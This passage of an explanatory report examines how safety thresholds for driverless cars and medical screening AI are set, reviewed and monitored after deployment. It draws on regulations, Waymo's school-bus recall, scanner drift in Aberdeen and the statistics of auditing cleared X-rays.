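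The company's calculation is correct only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose it rains heavily in 1% of encounters, and in that rain the camera fails 1 time in 20 and the lidar 1 time in 200. Each sensor can have the same overall failure rate as before, but the two fail together more often. The car would miss about 1 pedestrian in 400,000, 25 times the rate the company calculated.

### What changed in Europe in 2026

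The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly for cars that park themselves. Since 2022, manufacturers could sell driverless vehicles under a special scheme that limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year in the EU. The amendment sets the additional safety requirements needed to lift that limit for self-parking cars.

For those cars, the approval authority now sets the pass/fail criteria for tests. The amendment did not change the definition of unreasonable risk or the manufacturer's duty to set acceptance criteria. A robotaxi company in Europe therefore still proposes its own number, and the authority decides whether to accept the company's reasoning.

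### The UN rules have no pass mark

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The rules were expected to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

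A manufacturer has to provide four main things:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the car, with regular audits;
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, with evidence that the simulations are realistic;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is free from unreasonable risk;
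- monitoring and reporting of what happens after the car goes into service.

The rules require the car to drive at least as well as a competent and careful driver, but they give no figure for that standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, points out that the draft's performance requirements are qualitative. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must try to reduce the severity of any crash it can't avoid. Taken literally, that first requirement sets a tolerance of zero, which no fleet will meet for long, so an authority has to read it together with the requirement that the remaining risk be reasonable.

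Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). This approach makes sense because a manufacturer can tune a car to pass a fixed list of tests, and no list would cover everything that happens on a road. Its drawback is that two authorities could reach different decisions about the same car.

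In October 2026 Britain pointed out that some of the text's requirements have no matching instructions for assessing them, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Japan raised a problem with newer systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the car's path. Investigators may not be able to tell why such a car crashed, which makes it harder to argue that the company has fixed the cause.

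### Who is the careful driver?

Officials have drafted guidance on how to interpret the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a proposed amendment, a manufacturer should explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, and may combine several methods. No method would be presumed better than the others. The UN forum could adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

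A company can compare its car with a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a careful person would react. It runs both through the same simulated emergencies and compares the crashes. Or it can describe how careful people behave, such as slowing down beside parked cars, and show that its car does the same. The behavioural method covers the anticipation that prevents emergencies, while the reference driver gives a clearer result once an emergency has begun.

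The choice of driver model can decide whether a car passes. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, includes a reference driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger when another car cuts in, then 0.75 seconds to start braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, that driver needs about 2.5 seconds before impact to avoid a crash. The EU expects a fully automated vehicle to avoid the crash with only 1.64 seconds, so a car that matches the UN's reference driver could still fail the European test.

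A company could make its own standard easier to meet by choosing a slower reference driver. The draft guidance's only safeguard against this is a request that the company explain its choice, so the authority needs enough expertise to recognise a choice made to suit the company.

### Britain, the United States and China

| | Who decides before launch | What the car must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national approval authority | No more risk than comparable human-driven services |
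| Britain | The government | The safety of a careful and competent driver, and safer roads overall |
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle | Ordinary vehicle standards, with none for automated driving |
| California | The state's motor vehicle department | The company must be satisfied that the car is safe |
| China | The government | A mandatory national standard, from July 2027 |

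Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 combines two of the standards. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer than they would be without the cars. The fictional robotaxi, with 3 injury crashes per million miles, would probably make the roads safer, but a careful driver has only 2. Britain has in effect rejected the argument for releasing cars that are only slightly better than average. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to write the principles, and it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

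In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no official approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. Those standards cover things like brakes and seat belts. A company whose robotaxi is an ordinary car with added sensors can therefore meet them without showing the federal government how well the software drives.

U.S. federal standards must be specific and objective, which the UN's safety-case approach is not. Sidley concludes that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that can't adopt the text must notify the UN forum and give its reasons. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly adding a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act,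 which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over driverless cars and replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework.

States have filled some of the gap. In California, a company needs one permit to test cars without a driver and another to offer them to the public. It has to certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied they are safe. So the company judges its own evidence, but the state can withdraw the permit, as it did with Cruise.

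In 2025 California proposed rules that would require a safety case and a minimum test distance, set at 50,000 miles per stage for ordinary cars. Testing over that distance can reveal a badly flawed system but can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and at that rate a person would have a five-in-six chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

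China has gone furthest in making its requirements binding. On 30 July 2026 it published a mandatory standard to replace a voluntary one from 2024. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, in which a person must take over when the car asks, and Level 4 systems, which need no such help within the conditions they are designed for. Manufacturers must run simulations, field tests and road tests (Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026)).

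China's approach resembles the UN's but leaves less to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) quotes China's representative as saying that its rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. IGARR's *China* (2026) describes a March 2026 version of the standard that combined an assessment of the safety case with conformity tests. Fixed tests make it easier to treat companies equally, provided that passing them doesn't replace the broader safety case.

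### What goes into a safety case

A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. A company might claim that its robotaxi is safe for pedestrians in one city at up to 45 mph. To support this, it could argue that the car detects pedestrians in time, predicts where they will walk, brakes hard enough, and stays off the road in weather that blinds its sensors. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results or an analysis of past crashes.

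A reviewer can then look for the claim that fails. In Tempe, Uber's sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, so evidence about detection would have looked good. But a reviewer who asked for evidence about people crossing outside a crosswalk would have found that the software made no allowance for them.

Industry standards help companies find such gaps. Ciuffo and colleagues match two of them to different causes of risk. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a computer that crashes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it. The worst hazards get the strictest requirements, with a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. A driverless car has no driver who might step in, so more of its hazards fall into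 the strictest category.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a working camera can fail to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Under the standard, engineers search for conditions that cause such failures, reduce the known dangers, and test until they can argue that few unknown ones remain. The Tempe crash was largely this kind of failure because the software worked as designed, so a car that met every hardware target in ISO 26262 could have the same crash.

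Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that covers the safety case as a whole. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, including unusual road users, maintenance and the company's safety culture. It requires an independent assessment but sets no maximum crash rate. The lists are useful mainly because engineers tend to overlook the same things, but a company can address every topic and still make a weak argument.

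Standards bodies have tried to bring design, testing and monitoring together in newer guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. But BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published, which would include the cars of every established robotaxi company.

Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers. A robotaxi company with a deadline and millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same mistake. The best protection is a reviewer who has the time and knowledge to look for flaws in the argument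 and is free to reject it.

### Waymo's own answer

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it decides whether to release new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company, describes twelve acceptance criteria, including the predicted risk of collisions, performance in emergency tests, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and cybersecurity. Another criterion covers cars that get stuck or block traffic, so a new version can't pass by stopping whenever it is unsure.

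Using several criteria addresses some of the objections to a single average. A version that reduced crashes overall but behaved worse around cyclists could fail the criterion for vulnerable road users. One that often ran red lights could fail even if it had hit nobody. Company officials weigh all the results before they approve a release.

For emergency tests, Waymo built NIEON, its own model of a careful driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. In a 2022 study, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the original drivers with either the model or Waymo's software. In 16 cases where the replaced driver had to respond to someone else's mistake, the model avoided 10 of the crashes and the software avoided 12. The researchers estimated that the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software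 by 93%.

No real person is always attentive, so this comparison is stricter than one with the average driver. But the software's lead amounts to two crashes, and Waymo built the model, chose the cases and ran the simulation. The study is better evidence that the company has a demanding test for its software than that the software is safer than careful drivers everywhere it operates.

Favarò and colleagues explain what each of Waymo's criteria measures, but Waymo has not published the values a new version must reach. An outsider can't tell how much predicted risk would stop a release, or how often the company has rejected one. By contrast, the FDA published the sensitivity and specificity that IDx-DR had to achieve before it could examine patients without a doctor.

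## What changes once the system is in use?

An error rate from before launch was measured with particular doctors, scanners and patients, while somebody was checking the system's answers. Once the system is in use, the doctors may adapt to it, the scanners may change, and people may stop checking its answers.

### Doctors who know the software has deferred

Simulations of automation often assume that doctors will judge deferred cases as if the software did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states.

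Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing. They judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see only the reliable ones. For the second group, the researchers replaced 28 of the model's 135 predictions with the message "the model defers to you". About nine-tenths of those 28 predictions were wrong, and the results below cover only them.

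| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed, among patients who had them | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed, among patients without them | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Seeing the bad predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by ten percentage points. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Accuracy fell by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but by only 6 among physicians, who have longer training.

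Withholding the predictions restored most of the accuracy but changed the mix of mistakes. Suppose a system defers 1,000 such judgements, and the condition is present in half of them. At the rates in the table, clinicians without AI would miss the condition in 195 cases and wrongly diagnose it in 135. Clinicians who knew the model had deferred would miss it in 230 and wrongly diagnose it in 105. The total errors are almost the same, 330 and 335, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice the 35 additional missed cases.

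Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to answer a question confirming that it was not. The 35% rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. But the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of either increase. The comparison between the two randomised groups is more reliable, and there the main effect of withholding bad predictions was to halve the wrong diagnoses.

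In a rule-out scheme, by contrast, a radiologist who receives a mammogram would know that the software had not cleared it, and might become more suspicious of it.

### Reading a pile without the easy cases

More suspicion could be useful. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists might also find more cancers simply because cancer is more common among the remaining cases.

The best evidence for the effect of prevalence comes from a 2013 experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

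On those figures, radiologists found 60% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed. At Mirai's lower cut-off, they would need to find only 23% of such cancers to keep the total number missed from rising. But rule-out raises prevalence far less than the experiment did. At that cut-off, the share of mammograms with cancer among those radiologists read rises from 0.76% to 1.1%, and at the higher cut-off it rises to 2.2%. The experiment makes some improvement plausible but doesn't show that it would be large enough.

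Radiologists' reading may also get worse. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists left with only difficult chest X-rays will tire and make more mistakes. Radiologists who rarely see a normal film may also lose confidence in calling one normal, and trainees may never gain that confidence. The researchers suggest giving radiologists more breaks and returning a random selection of normal films to their lists. A hospital that adopts rule-out should measure its radiologists' detection and recall rates again after launch, because the earlier rates were measured on a different mix of films.

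### A scanner update in Aberdeen

Software in use can also receive images that differ from those its maker tested it on. Researchers in Aberdeen, Scotland, ran a commercial program called Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women from the local screening service. The maker had never evaluated Mia on the model of scanner used there. At the maker's standard cut-off, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%.

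The researchers gave the company a sample of local mammograms, and it calculated a higher cut-off. They then plotted the share of women flagged each month and saw it jump on four of the five scanners, at a different time on each. Using the image files, they traced each jump to an update to the scanner's own software. Mia had flagged between 8% and 13% of women in the months before the updates, and it flagged between 24% and 39% afterwards. Nobody had changed Mia, and the radiologists read the new images just as well as the old ones.

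The company then set two cut-offs, 0.27 for images from the old scanner software and 0.43 for images from the new. With these, Mia flagged 13.0% of women and caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening in the test data. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had flagged 5.4% and caught 261.

The Aberdeen update caused an error that a clinic would notice, a tripling of recalls. If an update lowered the scores instead, rule-out software would clear more women, including some with cancer, and the reduced workload would look like a success.

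Other services could easily have the same problem. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* reports a range of image-processing versions and settings across 498 machines, most of those in the British programme. The audit did not measure the effect on any AI system. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that most studies of screening software have used one site and one type of machine, so a hospital often can't look up how a product performs on its own equipment.

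Sometimes the AI never receives the images. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a later study in the same Scottish service, in which an old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI. Of the examinations it did receive, 10.4% went unread because they fell outside its permitted uses. A service that had planned its staffing around the software would have needed radiologists to read all of these examinations.

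### How a site resets its cut-off

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tried out a procedure for resetting the cut-off. They ran Google's mammography software at 12 London sites without letting its output affect any woman's care. They had set the first cut-offs using mammograms from about 2016, and the trial began in late 2023.

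After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers didn't yet know which women had cancer, so they used these percentages as a substitute. They required the software to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader and to lead to less than 2.5 times as many arbitrations as two human readers would.

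With the new cut-offs, the first service just met the limit on flags, at 6.7% against 4.7%, but the second missed it, at 10% against 4.7%. Kelly and colleagues point to newer scanners, a change in the human readers' habits and a higher share of women with cancer in the later weeks. They expect a new cut-off to correct for moderate changes but think large changes in the images may require retraining the software.

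A screening programme that uses rule-out software could adapt the procedure like this:

1. Record the scanner, its software version and the AI's version for every image. Without such records, the Aberdeen researchers could not have explained the jump.
2. Each week, compare the share of women the software flags with the share radiologists recall, separately for each scanner. If only the software's share jumps, the images have probably changed, not the women.
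3. Send every mammogram from the affected scanner to radiologists until the reset is complete.
4. Score a new batch from that scanner and choose a provisional cut-off by workload. If the programme normally clears 60% of mammograms, it sorts 2,000 new scores and takes the 1,200th lowest.
5. Check that cut-off against confirmed cancers from the same scanner, and lower it if the software would clear too many.
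6. Test the final cut-off on cases that played no part in choosing it, then resume the weekly checks.

Step 4 takes days or weeks because it needs no diagnoses, and 2,000 scores are enough to determine the automation rate to within about two percentage points. Step 5 can take much longer. The Aberdeen researchers supplied 200 confirmed cancers for the first reset, then had to find 35 more because so few had turned up since the scanner update.

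Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening for each group of women a programme wants to check. Their eight-week trial found 73 cancers. They estimate that finding 150 to 200 would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, which seems too low, because at the 0.76% rate in their own past data it would take about 20,000 to 26,000.

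A programme that stops after step 4 will learn very little about missed cancers from the share of women flagged. When prevalence doubled in the fictional programme, the false omission rate doubled too, but the share of mammograms the software flagged rose only from 40.4% to 40.9%, well within normal weekly variation.

If the reset involves a new cut-off from the manufacturer, an American hospital may also have to wait for FDA review, unless the manufacturer's change control plan already covers the change.

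### Errors that nobody sees

When a radiologist reads every film, the hospital can compare the radiologist's report with the software's result and investigate disagreements. Nash and colleagues point out that autonomous reporting removes this check. They doubt that hospitals can rely on staff to report errors, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices. A doctor whose patient turns out to have lung cancer may not realise that software cleared an X-ray six months earlier.

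One suggestion is that radiologists read a random sample of the films the software has cleared. Suppose the software clears 100,000 chest X-rays a year with a false omission rate of 0.1%, meaning 100 of them are abnormal. If radiologists audit 5% of the cleared films, or 5,000, they should expect to find five misses. By chance, the number will be below two or above nine in about 7% of years.

If the false omission rate doubles, the audit should find about ten misses a year instead of five. But ten misses in a year can also happen by chance at the old rate, so the hospital needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. The table uses rules that cause a false alarm no more than 5% of the time.

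| Films audited | Time at 5,000 a year | Misses expected at 0.1% | Misses expected at 0.2% | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 year | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 20,000 | 4 years | 20 | 40 | 29 | 97% |

After a year, the hospital would have only a slightly better than even chance of noticing. For a 90% chance, it would have to audit about 13,000 films over more than two and a half years. By then the software would have cleared about 260 more abnormal films than it would have at the old rate. Auditing 20% of films would reach the same 90% chance in about eight months but use up a fifth of the readings that the software saves.

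Auditors also miss some abnormal films. If they recognised only 72%, the share identified in the Danish hospitals' routine reports, they would find between three and four of the five misses on average. They might find fewer if they knew the software had classified the films as normal. The hospital can avoid that problem by mixing the audit films, unlabelled, into radiologists' ordinary lists. This would also give radiologists the normal films they need to stay in practice.

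The hospital can find more misses for the same number of audited films by auditing more of those that scored just below the cut-off. In the Mirai data, 7,561 of the mammograms cleared at a cut-off of 0.05 had scored above 0.04. They made up 18% of those cleared but included 18 of the 49 cancers. The hospital would still need a random sample of the lower scores, because software that can't recognise a disease may give films showing it a very low score. It would also have to weight the two samples correctly to estimate the overall miss rate.

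Breast-screening programmes can also count interval cancers, but these take two or three years to appear. Audits and interval cancers are therefore most useful for confirming that a system has stayed safe over several years. The weekly share of cases cleared reveals sudden changes much faster, as long as those changes affect the scores.

### Waymo and the school buses

A driverless car's mistakes are usually easier to see than a wrongly cleared X-ray, because other people are on the road. But a fault can spread through a whole fleet before anyone understands it. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, since children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the lights were still flashing.

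Waymo explained the cause in a filing with NHTSA, the federal regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had long had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The feature did no harm around school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

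| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix early |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
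| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a safety recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the safety recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Cars usually don't have to return to a garage for a software safety recall. Waymo had already updated its whole fleet by the time it filed this recall. The filing made the defect official and gave the regulator a stated fix whose results it could check. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

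The company's injury statistics would not have revealed the problem, because no one had been hurt. Monitoring a specific behaviour did reveal it, and Waymo updated its whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known case. People outside the company were also keeping track. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for its investigation. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded every car that passed illegally, whether or not Waymo knew about it, so they worked much like an independent audit.

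Those cameras also provided evidence that the fix was incomplete. The Austin school district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. By late January, the district had documented 23, according to Blad's (2026) *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

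One of the later cases involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Because the car had deferred to a person as its designers intended, a company that measures only its software's errors would not count this one.

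In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the safety recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

It is hard for a company to show quickly that it has fixed a rare fault. Waymo told a local television station that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show only that the violation rate was below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet with 3,000 encounters a week would still pass about three buses illegally every week. Eight months without a citation is much stronger evidence, though police don't cite every violation and the schools were closed for part of that time.

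### Who can tighten the threshold or stop the service?

The maker can usually act fastest. Waymo's committees chose the fix and its release date without needing anyone's permission. The company could also have kept its cars away from school buses by suspending service during the hours when children travel.

The school district wanted Waymo to stop operating at those times but could only ask. In November 2025 a federal official followed up the district's letter by asking Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In January 2026 the district was still asking, and was considering legal action. NHTSA can order a safety recall only after it investigates and establishes that a vehicle has a safety defect, and companies normally act before it gives an order.

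A state that issues permits can act faster. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to ban its cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's earlier corrections had not worked, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

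California in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states, where California has no authority.

Waymo's reported safety record is not a strong argument against California's freeway ban. The company said that nobody had been hurt in the construction zones, and the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that its crash rate per million miles is falling. But Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't show how safe the cars are around road workers there. The DMV also didn't have to wait for a death to conclude that a repeated, uncorrected mistake was dangerous.

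A hospital can stop using the software at any time, even if it isn't allowed to change the cut-off. The FDA can order a dangerous device off the market, European authorities can restrict or withdraw one, and a notified body can suspend a device's certificate. All of these actions depend on someone first noticing a problem, which is much less likely when the software wrongly marks an X-ray as normal than when a car makes a mistake in a construction zone.

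A hospital can stop using the software only if it still has enough radiologists to read the mammograms. At the cut-off of 10, radiologists in the fictional programme read 4,044 of every 10,000 mammograms. If the software failed its weekly check and the programme went back to reading everything, their workload would immediately rise to about two and a half times its previous level. A programme that had let its spare radiologists go would have to either accept a long backlog or keep using software it no longer trusted.
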